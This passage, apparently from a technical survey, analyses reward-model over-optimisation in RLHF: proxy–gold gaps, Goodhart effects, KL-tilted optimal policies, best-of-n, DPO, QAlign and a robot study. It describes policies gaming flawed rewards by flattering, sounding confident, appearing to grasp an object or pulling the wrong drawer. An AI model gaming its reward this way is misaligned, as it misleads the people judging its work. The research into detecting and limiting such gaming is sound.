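The proxy–gold gap is the difference between a policy's average proxy score and its average gold score. Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. It differs from both the score gap and the model error.

Suppose a reward model judges accuracy correctly but adds 2 points for a confident tone. A policy that learns to be more accurate gains equally on the proxy and gold scores, so the gap between them is zero. A policy that learns only to sound confident has a gap of 2, and one that stops halfway there has a gap of 1. All three share the same reward model, so the gap depends on how far and in which direction the optimiser moved the policy, as well as on the reward model's errors. The gap is zero at the starting policy for every proxy, however bad, because the researchers set both average scores to zero there.

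The gap between the proxy score and the true reward can also be large when the proxy is harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Best-of-n picks the same response with either one, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. The 2022 study shifts the scores, which removes this particular error.

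Finding the model error would require J(b), the gold reward of the policy that maximises the proxy. Without a KL penalty, that policy gives the highest-scoring of all possible responses, which may not appear even among 60,000 samples. The fitted laws don't give J(b) either, because both fall without limit as d grows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names three possible sources of over-optimisation: a reward model that can't represent the preferences, one that overfits its training data, and imperfect training of the policy. It calls their relative importance an open question, which can't be answered from the gap alone.

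If the average gold reward falls as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the proxy must be ranking worse responses above better ones. The program always picks the sample with the highest proxy score, and adding samples can never lower that score. A falling PPO curve doesn't prove as much, since training can also damage a policy in ways the proxy never rewarded.

Coste and colleagues supported this attribution by changing the proxy while keeping the optimiser the same. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores, so a bad response had to score highly on all five to be selected. They also tried using the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, best-of-n showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats. With PPO, the decline shrank but didn't vanish. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed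 it without a notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2. The five models share their data and architecture, so they probably share some errors too, and PPO may have optimised far enough to exploit them.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants through a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the proxy is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. A response with a very high proxy score probably has both high quality and lucky noise. If X and Z are normally distributed with mean zero, a response with proxy score s has an expected gold reward of

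s · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the expected gold reward at a proxy score of 4 is 3. The proxy score is too high, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold reward on average, so noise of this kind can't explain a falling curve.

Extremal effects occur when optimisation leads to outputs so unlike the training data that a relationship the reward model learned there no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then writes ever longer answers, past the point where length helps, and the gold reward can fall.

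On this reading, the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the regressional effect is the amount by which its slope exceeds a. The constant b mostly reflects extremal effects. It shrank as the proxies grew, which would mean that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with the size of the proxy.

The reading is plausible, but it rests on the shape of the curves, without a separate measurement of noise or unfamiliarity. It is also less secure for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n, because the value of the logarithm in the term b·log d depends on the unit of distance. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would move part of the curve from one constant to the other without any change in the policy. The best-of-n terms don't have this problem.

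The other two categories in the classification are causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. In causal effects, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it, and the researchers expected the curves to look the same as for regressional effects. In adversarial effects, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws might fail for stronger models.

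### The gold model as a stand-in for people

The design's main limitation is that it measures how a small reward model differs from a large one, but not how the large one differs from people. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also be wrong about what people want. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to satisfy its human judges by only appearing to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may make correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same responses, those responses count as good in the experiment.

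The 2022 labels contained no noise. Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, so they repeated their experiments with a quarter of the labels wrong and again found over-optimisation. These labels are more realistic, but random mistakes don't reproduce the systematic errors that people share.

A study of story writing shows how much the choice of gold model can matter. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used proxy judges that read two stories and pick the better one, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

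Even among the reasoning judges, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well the policy would do. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge stood at 542. The 2022 study had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimisation. The story-writing results count against this as a general rule, because a test on fixed examples doesn't show which errors a policy will encounter as it changes.

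The advantage of the direct judges is less certain. They differed from the reasoning judges in training method as well as format. The gold model was also a direct judge, trained by the same method as the direct proxies, so it may make the same mistakes as they do. The gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs from the dataset it was trained on, but nobody checked its scores for the optimised stories against people's judgements. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

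### The value of more preference data

More data should reduce the proxy's errors. In the 2022 study, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't change the gold reward, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues didn't find as clean a law for data as for the size of the reward model.

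Aouad and colleagues propose that the highest gold reward best-of-n reaches grows roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The exact form is uncertain, because log M fitted about as well for their smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit.

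Their theory combines both limits on the gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses in the model that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit, and only more data can. The practical advice is to let the permitted KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It comes from a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, and the gold scores in the experiment were visibly skewed.

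### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can also collect comparisons in rounds, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses and then optimising again. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the result. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

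The predicted gain from k rounds, compared with a single round over the same total distance, is b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29, so the prediction already implies diminishing returns. Repetition doesn't change the term with coefficient a, so it shouldn't reduce regressional effects.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. The difference between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The gold reward collapsed to below zero beyond about 200 nats in the first round, but in the fourth it stayed positive for every way of combining the data. Training each reward model on all the comparisons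 collected so far worked best.

The general pattern matched the prediction, but the mechanism was different. The most reliable method restarted the policy from its original version in every round, so its distance from that version didn't accumulate, and the reward model improved as it gained data. The method closest to the 2022 assumptions, in which each round continued from the last policy, did worst. After it over-optimised in the second round, its average gold reward never rose above zero again, although the same scheme for combining data gave steady improvement when the policy restarted. The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of randomness in the policy's outputs, which limited its ability to explore. Reward error and optimiser error interact here, because an early flaw in the reward can leave a policy that is hard to optimise even with a better reward.

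Average scores can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions of scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They scaled both reward models to mean zero and variance one and scored responses to 2,000 unseen prompts. Writing k(r, r′) for a similarity that shrinks as two scores move apart, they estimated

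MMD² = average k within the proxy scores + average k within the gold scores − 2 × average k between the two sets.

In each round, the discrepancy fell at first and then rose again at high KL, and it rose fastest in the first round. So even after several rounds, the reward models still differed on heavily optimised policies, including where their averages were close.

This measure can also mislead, because it compares two collections of scores without matching them response by response. Suppose the gold model scores three responses −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy scores the same responses 1, 0 and −1. The two collections are identical, so the MMD between them is zero, even though the proxy ranks the responses backwards. A low MMD therefore does not guarantee that optimising the proxy is safe.

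### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without first building a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting policy as a reference. The policy π defines an implicit reward, β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π₀ is the reference policy and β controls how strongly training keeps π close to π₀.

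In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. When the constraint on that movement was loose, the policies often performed best after a quarter of the training data.

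The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form the earlier study used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the shape of a curve doesn't reliably identify the optimiser that produced it.

These methods also rule out the comparison the 2022 study relied on. The policy and the implicit reward are one network, so researchers can't give the same learned reward to a second optimiser. Even exact training may not give a unique result. Rafailov and colleagues imagine a prompt with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that chooses each of these two half the time minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Both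 policies are exact optima, so neither has a score gap. But the third response could be excellent or terrible, so the model error depends on which optimum training reaches.

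## The exact optimum under a KL penalty as a reference for language models

Nobody can find the response that a reward model would score highest, but with a KL penalty the best policy is easy to write down. This tilted policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The experiments with PPO and best-of-n lacked this reference point, which lets researchers define how far an optimiser fell short under the proxy without knowing whether the reward is right.

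### Deriving the optimum and the score gap

Take one prompt, a reference policy π₀ and a proxy reward r. The penalised objective of a policy π is

F(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

F(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their sum Z. It is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

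π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting it into the objective leaves

F(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical. The tilted policy π* is therefore the unique optimum, and its value is β log Z. Any other policy π scores lower by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). Each prompt has its own Z, so the gap for a set of prompts is the average of the gaps for the individual prompts.

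The equation appears in many parts of the literature. *Follow the Winners* (2026) calls it the Gibbs identity. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a version for language models, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies it separately to each state of a decision problem.

The penalty strength β sets how strongly the tilted policy favours reward. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. As *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out, any policy that produces it has an objective of minus infinity.

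The identity does not contain the gold reward, so optimiser error in the proxy's units is a separate question from whether the proxy is good. Comparing two optimisers is easier than measuring the error of either, because β log Z cancels. A researcher can sample responses from each trained policy, average the reward minus the penalty for each, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference between the two score gaps, although neither gap is known.

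### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay, and the model has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a noncommittal response with probability 0.6, a useful one with probability 0.3 and a flattering one with probability 0.1. In that order, the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the reward model overrates flattery.

With β = 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Their sum, Z, is 2.15, and the best possible value is log 2.15, or 0.77. Dividing each weight by Z gives the tilted policy in the third row.

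| Policy | Noncommittal | Useful | Flattering | Penalised proxy objective | Score gap | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Trained | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Tilted | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Overshooting | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

The trained policy has a proxy reward of 0.75 and a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference, so its penalised objective is 0.67 and its score gap is 0.10. Its gold reward is 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the exact optimum, so reaching the optimum would make the responses worse.

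The policy in the last row has the same score gap, but it flatters more than is optimal even under the proxy, and its gold reward is −0.30. The identity measures a policy's distance from the tilted policy, but not the direction.

To split the true loss into the two brackets, we have to choose a true objective. Suppose it is the gold reward minus the same KL penalty. The identity then also applies to the gold reward. The best policy tilts the reference by the gold rewards, giving probabilities of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, and has a true value of 0.37. The proxy's tilted policy has a true value of −0.26, and the trained policy has a true value of 0.22. The model error is therefore 0.63 and the optimiser's contribution is −0.48, for a total loss of 0.15. For the overshooting policy, the model error is still 0.63, but the optimiser adds 0.75.

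If the true objective is the gold reward alone, the best policy always gives the useful response and scores 1. The model error is then 0.96 and the optimiser's contribution is −0.26, for a total loss of 0.70. This version makes sense if the designer uses the penalty only to protect against a faulty reward model, and the first makes sense if staying close to the reference policy is valuable in itself, for example because it preserves the model's other abilities.

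The proxy objective involves the same choice. Without the penalty, the best policy always flatters and scores 2, so the trained policy falls short by 1.25 instead of 0.10.

### A falling curve with an exact optimiser

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, used the tilted policy to reproduce over-optimisation in a problem small enough to solve exactly. The three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The preference data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Preferences are noisy, so the third option wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, fitting the reward model fully puts the third option infinitely far above the first, because no other comparison limits the difference. As the penalty weakens, the exact optimum then moves to the third option and the true reward falls to zero.

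An invented example shows the true reward rising and then falling as β decreases. Let the reference policy choose the three options with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and let the learned rewards be 1, 0 and 5. The true reward is the probability of choosing the first option. It starts at 0.50, rises to 0.57 when β is 2, falls to 0.41 when β is 1 and reaches 0.02 when β is 0.5. As in the small decision problems solved by value iteration, every policy is an exact optimum, so the fall comes entirely from error in the learned reward. Here, though, the error arises as it might in practice, from a response that the preference data hardly cover.

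After each pass through the training data, Zhu and colleagues replace the recorded preferences with less certain ones based on the model's own predictions, so that a single comparison can't push a reward to infinity.

### Estimating the best possible value

For a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible response, so it has to be estimated. The simplest way to estimate β log Z is to draw N responses from the reference policy, average exp(r/β) over them, take the logarithm and multiply by β. This requires no training.

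The estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. A sample with too few high-reward responses lowers the estimate by more than a sample with too many raises it. In the essay example, the average estimate is 0.50 from one response and 0.60 from two, while the true value is 0.77. Since the trained policy scores 0.67, either estimate would make it appear to beat the optimum, which is impossible.

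The bias gets much worse as β shrinks. For large N it is roughly −βv/(2N), where v is the variance of exp(r/β) divided by the square of its mean. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, v is exp(1/β²) − 1, which is 1.7 when β is 1, 54 when β is 0.5 and almost 9 million when β is 0.25. As β approaches zero, the best possible value approaches the highest reward of any response, so estimating it becomes as hard as the infeasible exact search. The estimate can never exceed the highest reward in the sample.

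Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this estimate when training models to solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They prove that the bias shrinks quickly as N grows, as long as the reference policy's chance of solving the problem isn't too close to zero. In their experiments they draw eight responses per problem and set β to 0.5 for the estimate but 0.001 for training.

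If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight responses are wrong, which makes the estimate 0. With β at 0.5, the true value is 0.03, so the error is small. With β at 0.001, the true value is 0.995, and the estimate misses nearly all of it. The larger β makes the estimate much more stable, which suits its role as a fixed offset in the training loss. But the value at the larger β can't serve as the reference point for the trained policy's score gap, because it is the optimum of a different objective.

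Rare responses with high rewards can make a sampled estimate of the optimum far too low, even at a moderate β. Suppose the essay example had a fourth response, a string of nonsense that the reference policy produces once in a billion tries and the reward model scores at 30. With β = 1 its weight is about 10,700, so it gets almost all of the tilted policy's probability and raises the best possible value from 0.77 to 9.3. A sample of a million responses from the reference policy would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the trained policy's estimated score gap would then still be about 0.1 when the true gap is 8.6.

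Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the extreme case, in which very high rewards become rare so slowly that the average of exp(r/β) is infinite. No tilted policy exists in this case, and a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward within any KL limit. Moving 1% of the probability to a one-in-a-billion response adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence, however high its reward. They propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises such large increases in probability more heavily. They acknowledge that common open reward models look fairly well behaved on ordinary prompts, so they added heavy tails artificially in some of their experiments.

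A single exact sample from the tilted policy makes it possible to estimate an upper bound on log Z as well as a lower one. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows how. In the simplest version, the lower estimate is the logarithm of the average weight of K reference responses. The upper estimate uses the same formula, but with the exact sample replacing one of the K responses. In the essay example, the average bounds are 0.50 and 1.06 for K = 1, and 0.60 and 0.94 for K = 2. Subtracting the trained policy's objective of 0.67 from the upper bound gives an upper bound on its score gap.

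To tighten the bounds, Zhao and colleagues build the K responses token by token. A learned function predicts how promising each unfinished response is, and the algorithm copies the promising ones and drops the others. The exact sample is harder to obtain. Some targets allow it by construction, for example when the reward is the log-probability of a label that the researchers can simulate. Rejection sampling also works if the highest possible reward is known and acceptable responses aren't too rare. An arbitrary reward model usually meets neither condition.

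They also recommend measuring the divergence in both directions, because the score gap alone can make a serious loss of variety look minor. Suppose the tilted policy π* divides its probability evenly between two kinds of good answer, and PPO learns only one of them. KL(π ‖ π*) is then log 2, so the score gap is only 0.69β. The reverse divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), is infinite, because the trained policy never produces the other kind of answer, which the tilted policy produces half the time.

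### Best-of-n and the optimal win rate

Best-of-n can be compared with an optimum that is exactly computable, because it uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. Let u again be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. A policy's win rate, the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy, is the average of u. Maximising the win rate at a given KL divergence is therefore the same penalised problem with u in place of the reward. The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where c depends on the permitted divergence, while best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

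These factors have different shapes but give nearly the same win rate. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, shows that best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), always within one percentage point of the optimum at the same KL divergence. The difference is largest at n = 2, where the paper's formulas give 66.7% for best-of-n and 67.6% for the optimum. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%. The proof assumes there are so many possible responses that ties don't matter.

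*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives an objective for which best-of-n has no score gap. If the reward is the logarithm of u, with a small correction for ties, and β is 1/(n − 1), the tilted policy is exactly the best-of-n distribution. Increasing n is therefore equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. The logarithm gives bad responses very low rewards: a response in the middle of the ranking scores 0.7 less than one at the top, and a response at the 1st percentile scores 4.6 less.

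Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this objective resists reward hacking better than the raw reward does, partly because it depends only on ranks. It should help when the reward model's only mistake is exaggerating a good response's score, but it can't help when the model ranks a bad response first, because that response stays first when scores are converted to ranks.

This near-optimality concerns only the optimiser, because the same reward selects the response and decides which response wins. Best-of-1,000 wins 99.9% of such comparisons at about 5.9 nats, and no policy could do noticeably better. If the reward model is wrong, best-of-n is just as close to the optimum of the wrong objective. A nearly optimal win rate also doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal average reward, because the nonsense response worth 30 points hardly affects the win rate but dominates the tilted policy for the raw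 reward.

Since best-of-n is close to the limit, much of the extra KL that PPO used in the 2022 over-optimisation experiments must have done little to raise the proxy score. That extra KL doesn't count as optimiser error, though, because PPO's objective in those experiments had no KL penalty.

### PPO with the true reward

Another way to isolate the optimiser is to give it a reward that is correct by definition. The model error is then zero, and any shortfall comes from the optimiser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. One version of PPO learned from the classifier directly, and another learned from a reward model trained on preference pairs. DPO used only preference pairs, which the researchers had labelled with the classifier.

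They varied how strongly each method held the policy to its starting point, evaluated the policies every 100 steps across 22 training runs, and plotted average true reward against KL divergence. The highest reward at each divergence forms a frontier. Tilted policies trace the best possible frontier, because a policy with more reward than a tilted policy at the same divergence would have a penalised objective above β log Z, which the identity rules out.

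DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward. This held for both an off-the-shelf implementation of that version of PPO and one with normalised rewards and further tuning. PPO therefore did not reach the highest achievable reward even with a perfect reward model. DPO may also have been below the best possible frontier, so the gap between them is only a lower bound on PPO's shortfall.

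Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause of PPO's instability that also follows from the identity. Subtracting β log Z from every reward for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but it centres the rewards and makes PPO's updates less noisy. Without a good estimate of β log Z, training can be unstable even if the objective is correct.

In the DPO paper's summarisation experiment, DPO beat the human-written summaries in about 61% of comparisons and PPO in 57%. That result is weaker evidence about the optimiser, because PPO used a learned reward model and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

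The sentiment result might apply only to those PPO implementations. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO had performed poorly in academic comparisons because of its settings. They trained models with 34 billion parameters to write programs, with rewards based on test cases. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table adds one change at a time. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems solved by at least one of five programs, and the other two columns use 10 and 1,000 programs per problem on CodeContest, a harder set.

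| Training | APPS, 5 programs | CodeContest, 10 programs | CodeContest, 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

An advantage measures how much better a response did than expected, and normalising it keeps the updates at a steady size. The first two changes leave the reward and the penalty alone, so the rise from 18.0% to 42.3% on APPS comes from better optimisation. The third change gradually moves the reference policy towards the trained one, which relaxes the penalty and so alters the objective. Its gain of 2.1 points may come from the new objective rather than from better optimisation.

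Baseline PPO seems to do very badly on APPS, but this may be partly because its programs became less varied. On CodeContest, it solved more problems than the starting model with 10 programs but fewer with 1,000, which is what we'd expect if its programs had become more alike. The reward scores each program separately and gives no credit for variety, so the drop with 1,000 programs doesn't prove that PPO failed to raise its own objective.

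Xu and colleagues also found that PPO outperformed DPO, reversing the earlier ranking. An iterative form of DPO, with labels from the same tests, reached 34.2% on the introductory problems, below the model it started from. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. These results show that PPO can do much better than its early reputation suggested. They don't overturn the 2023 sentiment result, because success rates alone don't show how much reward a policy achieves at a given KL.

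Brantley and colleagues found a smaller gap when the reward was answer correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method solved 76.2% of 500 competition problems at a reported divergence of 0.078, while PPO solved 74.4% at 0.133. The difference of nine problems may be due to chance, but PPO was no more accurate despite its higher divergence.

### A Markov chain that approaches the tilted policy

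Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approach the tilted policy without training anything. Their method, QAlign, spends its computation on one prompt at a time and produces a Markov chain, a sequence of responses in which each depends only on the one before. It starts with a response from the reference policy and repeats three steps. It picks a random position in the current response, has the language model rewrite everything from that position onwards, and then accepts the new version or keeps the old one. The probability of accepting is the smaller of 1 and

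exp[(r(new) − r(old))/β] × length(old)/length(new).

With β = 1, a new version of equal length that scores one point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. A version that scores one point higher is certain to be accepted unless it is more than 2.7 times as long. The length ratio corrects for any particular position being less likely to be picked in a longer response. Z and the model's token probabilities cancel out of the rule, so the method only requires generating text and scoring it.

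A simplified chain for the essay example shows why the rule leads to the right distribution. Each proposal is a completely new response from the reference policy, and all responses have the same length. From the noncommittal response, the chain proposes the flattering one 10% of the time and always accepts it. From the flattering response, it proposes the noncommittal one 60% of the time and accepts it with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. Under the tilted policy, the chain spends 27.9% of its steps on the noncommittal response and 34.3% on the flattering one, so moves in each direction make up 2.8% of all steps. Moves between the other pairs also balance, so the proportions stay the same.

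Real responses may need a very long chain, because the beginning of a response changes only when the random position falls near the start and the chain accepts the rewritten text. After any finite number of steps, QAlign still has some optimiser error. The identity defines the size of this error, but measuring it would require the probability that the chain produces each response, which nobody can compute for a long text.

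Faria and Smith compared QAlign with methods that draw independent responses from the same 8-billion-parameter model, TÜLU3-8B-SFT. They averaged results over five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, with 1,024 responses per question.

| Method | Role of the reward model | Final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Picks one response | Highest-scoring response | 53.5% |
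| Majority voting | None | Most common answer | 62.3% |
| Weighted voting | Weights the votes | Answer with the most weight | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Steers the chain | Most common answer | 67.1% |

QAlign beat best-of-n on all five benchmarks, by 13.6 points on average, but the two methods also choose their final answers differently. Best-of-n returns its highest-scoring response, while QAlign takes a vote over the whole chain, or uses minimum Bayes risk decoding where answers are open-ended. Majority voting does not use the reward model and still beats best-of-n by 8.8 points, so the different decision rule could account for most of QAlign's lead. The remaining 4.8 points are a better indication of the gain from steering towards the tilted policy.

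Weighted voting is a closer comparison. It weights each reference response in proportion to exp(r/β), so with unlimited samples it would target the same tilted policy as QAlign and return the same answer. The 7.9-point difference between them therefore reflects how well each approximates that target. Most of the difference comes from the instruction-following benchmark, where weighted voting scored 49.5% and QAlign 75.4%. On the other four benchmarks, QAlign led by an average of 3.3 points.

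A separate experiment used a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics problems. Best-of-n's error rate fell at first and was below QAlign's for a while, but it eventually rose, whereas QAlign's kept falling over the range tested. The reward model was less reliable on variants of the problems with changed numbers and irrelevant extra clauses. On these, QAlign caught up with majority voting given enough computation but didn't beat it, so the reward model added little.

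Faria and Smith attribute the contrast between the two methods to the effect of extra computation. QAlign holds β fixed, so a longer chain brings the responses closer to the same target, whereas increasing n in best-of-n changes the target. If rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, best-of-n resembles a tilted policy whose β shrinks as n grows. Their formula gives a β of about 0.73σ for 10 samples, 0.32σ for 1,000 and 0.21σ for a million. The approximation depends on strong assumptions, but it agrees with the exact result in *BOND* that increasing n weakens the penalty.

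A fixed target limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model, but further steps towards that target can still make the policy worse. In the essay example, the trained policy's gold reward would fall from 0.30 to 0.04 if the policy converged to its fixed target. QAlign's steady gains therefore depend on choosing a β whose tilted policy is worth approaching. The researchers chose β using 128 samples from the school mathematics training data, so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals, and kept the same value for all five benchmarks. This acceptance rate measures how easily the chain moves between responses, so it can't show whether the chain is moving towards better ones.

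## Robot policies compared with a computable optimum

Researchers can also use the tilted policy to predict, before any training, which behaviours optimisation should make more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on robots. In a simulator, a program can determine the outcome of each attempt from the objects' positions, so the team could train the same policy on a learned reward and on the true one.

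In the main task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A wrong-object failure is an attempt in which the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the arm achieves very little.

The robots run diffusion policies, networks that start from random noise and refine it in several steps into a short series of movements. PPO adjusted all 252 million parameters of the refining network, called the denoiser, over 5,040 practice attempts. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *Robometer*, 2026). Robometer estimates progress and success from video frames and a written instruction. Luo and colleagues kept its weights fixed, gave it eight frames of each attempt, and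 used its final success probability as the reward.

### The same optimiser with the true reward

As a control, the researchers rewarded the policy for how far the middle drawer actually opened, and kept the starting policy, the optimiser and the number of attempts the same. If PPO or the task layout caused wrong-object failures, those failures should also rise in the control. The researchers also tried RoboReward-8B, a reward model from *RoboReward* (2026). The table shows changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

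| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The wrong-object rate rose 9.2 points more under Robometer than under the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. Three further runs with each reward brought the difference to 8.3 points. The policies moved about equally far from the starting policy, by 2.5 nats per decision under Robometer and 2.3 under the true reward, so stronger optimisation doesn't explain the gap.

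The effect carried over to a real robot arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the true-reward policies. The interval for the difference between the two trained groups is wide, about 4 to 25 percentage points, but excludes zero.

The control shows how the choice of reward changes what this optimiser produces. It doesn't measure the model error, J(c) − J(b), because that would require knowing the optimum under each reward. Even after training on the true reward, the simulated robot failed in about 69% of attempts. The true reward has no model error, so that shortfall comes from limited training or the network's limits.

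### Two checks that missed the problem

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. A randomly chosen success from the starting policy outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. But this figure combines two very different comparisons. Successes outscored other failures 91.4% of the time and wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures, so they had little effect on the average:

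0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% = 85.0%.

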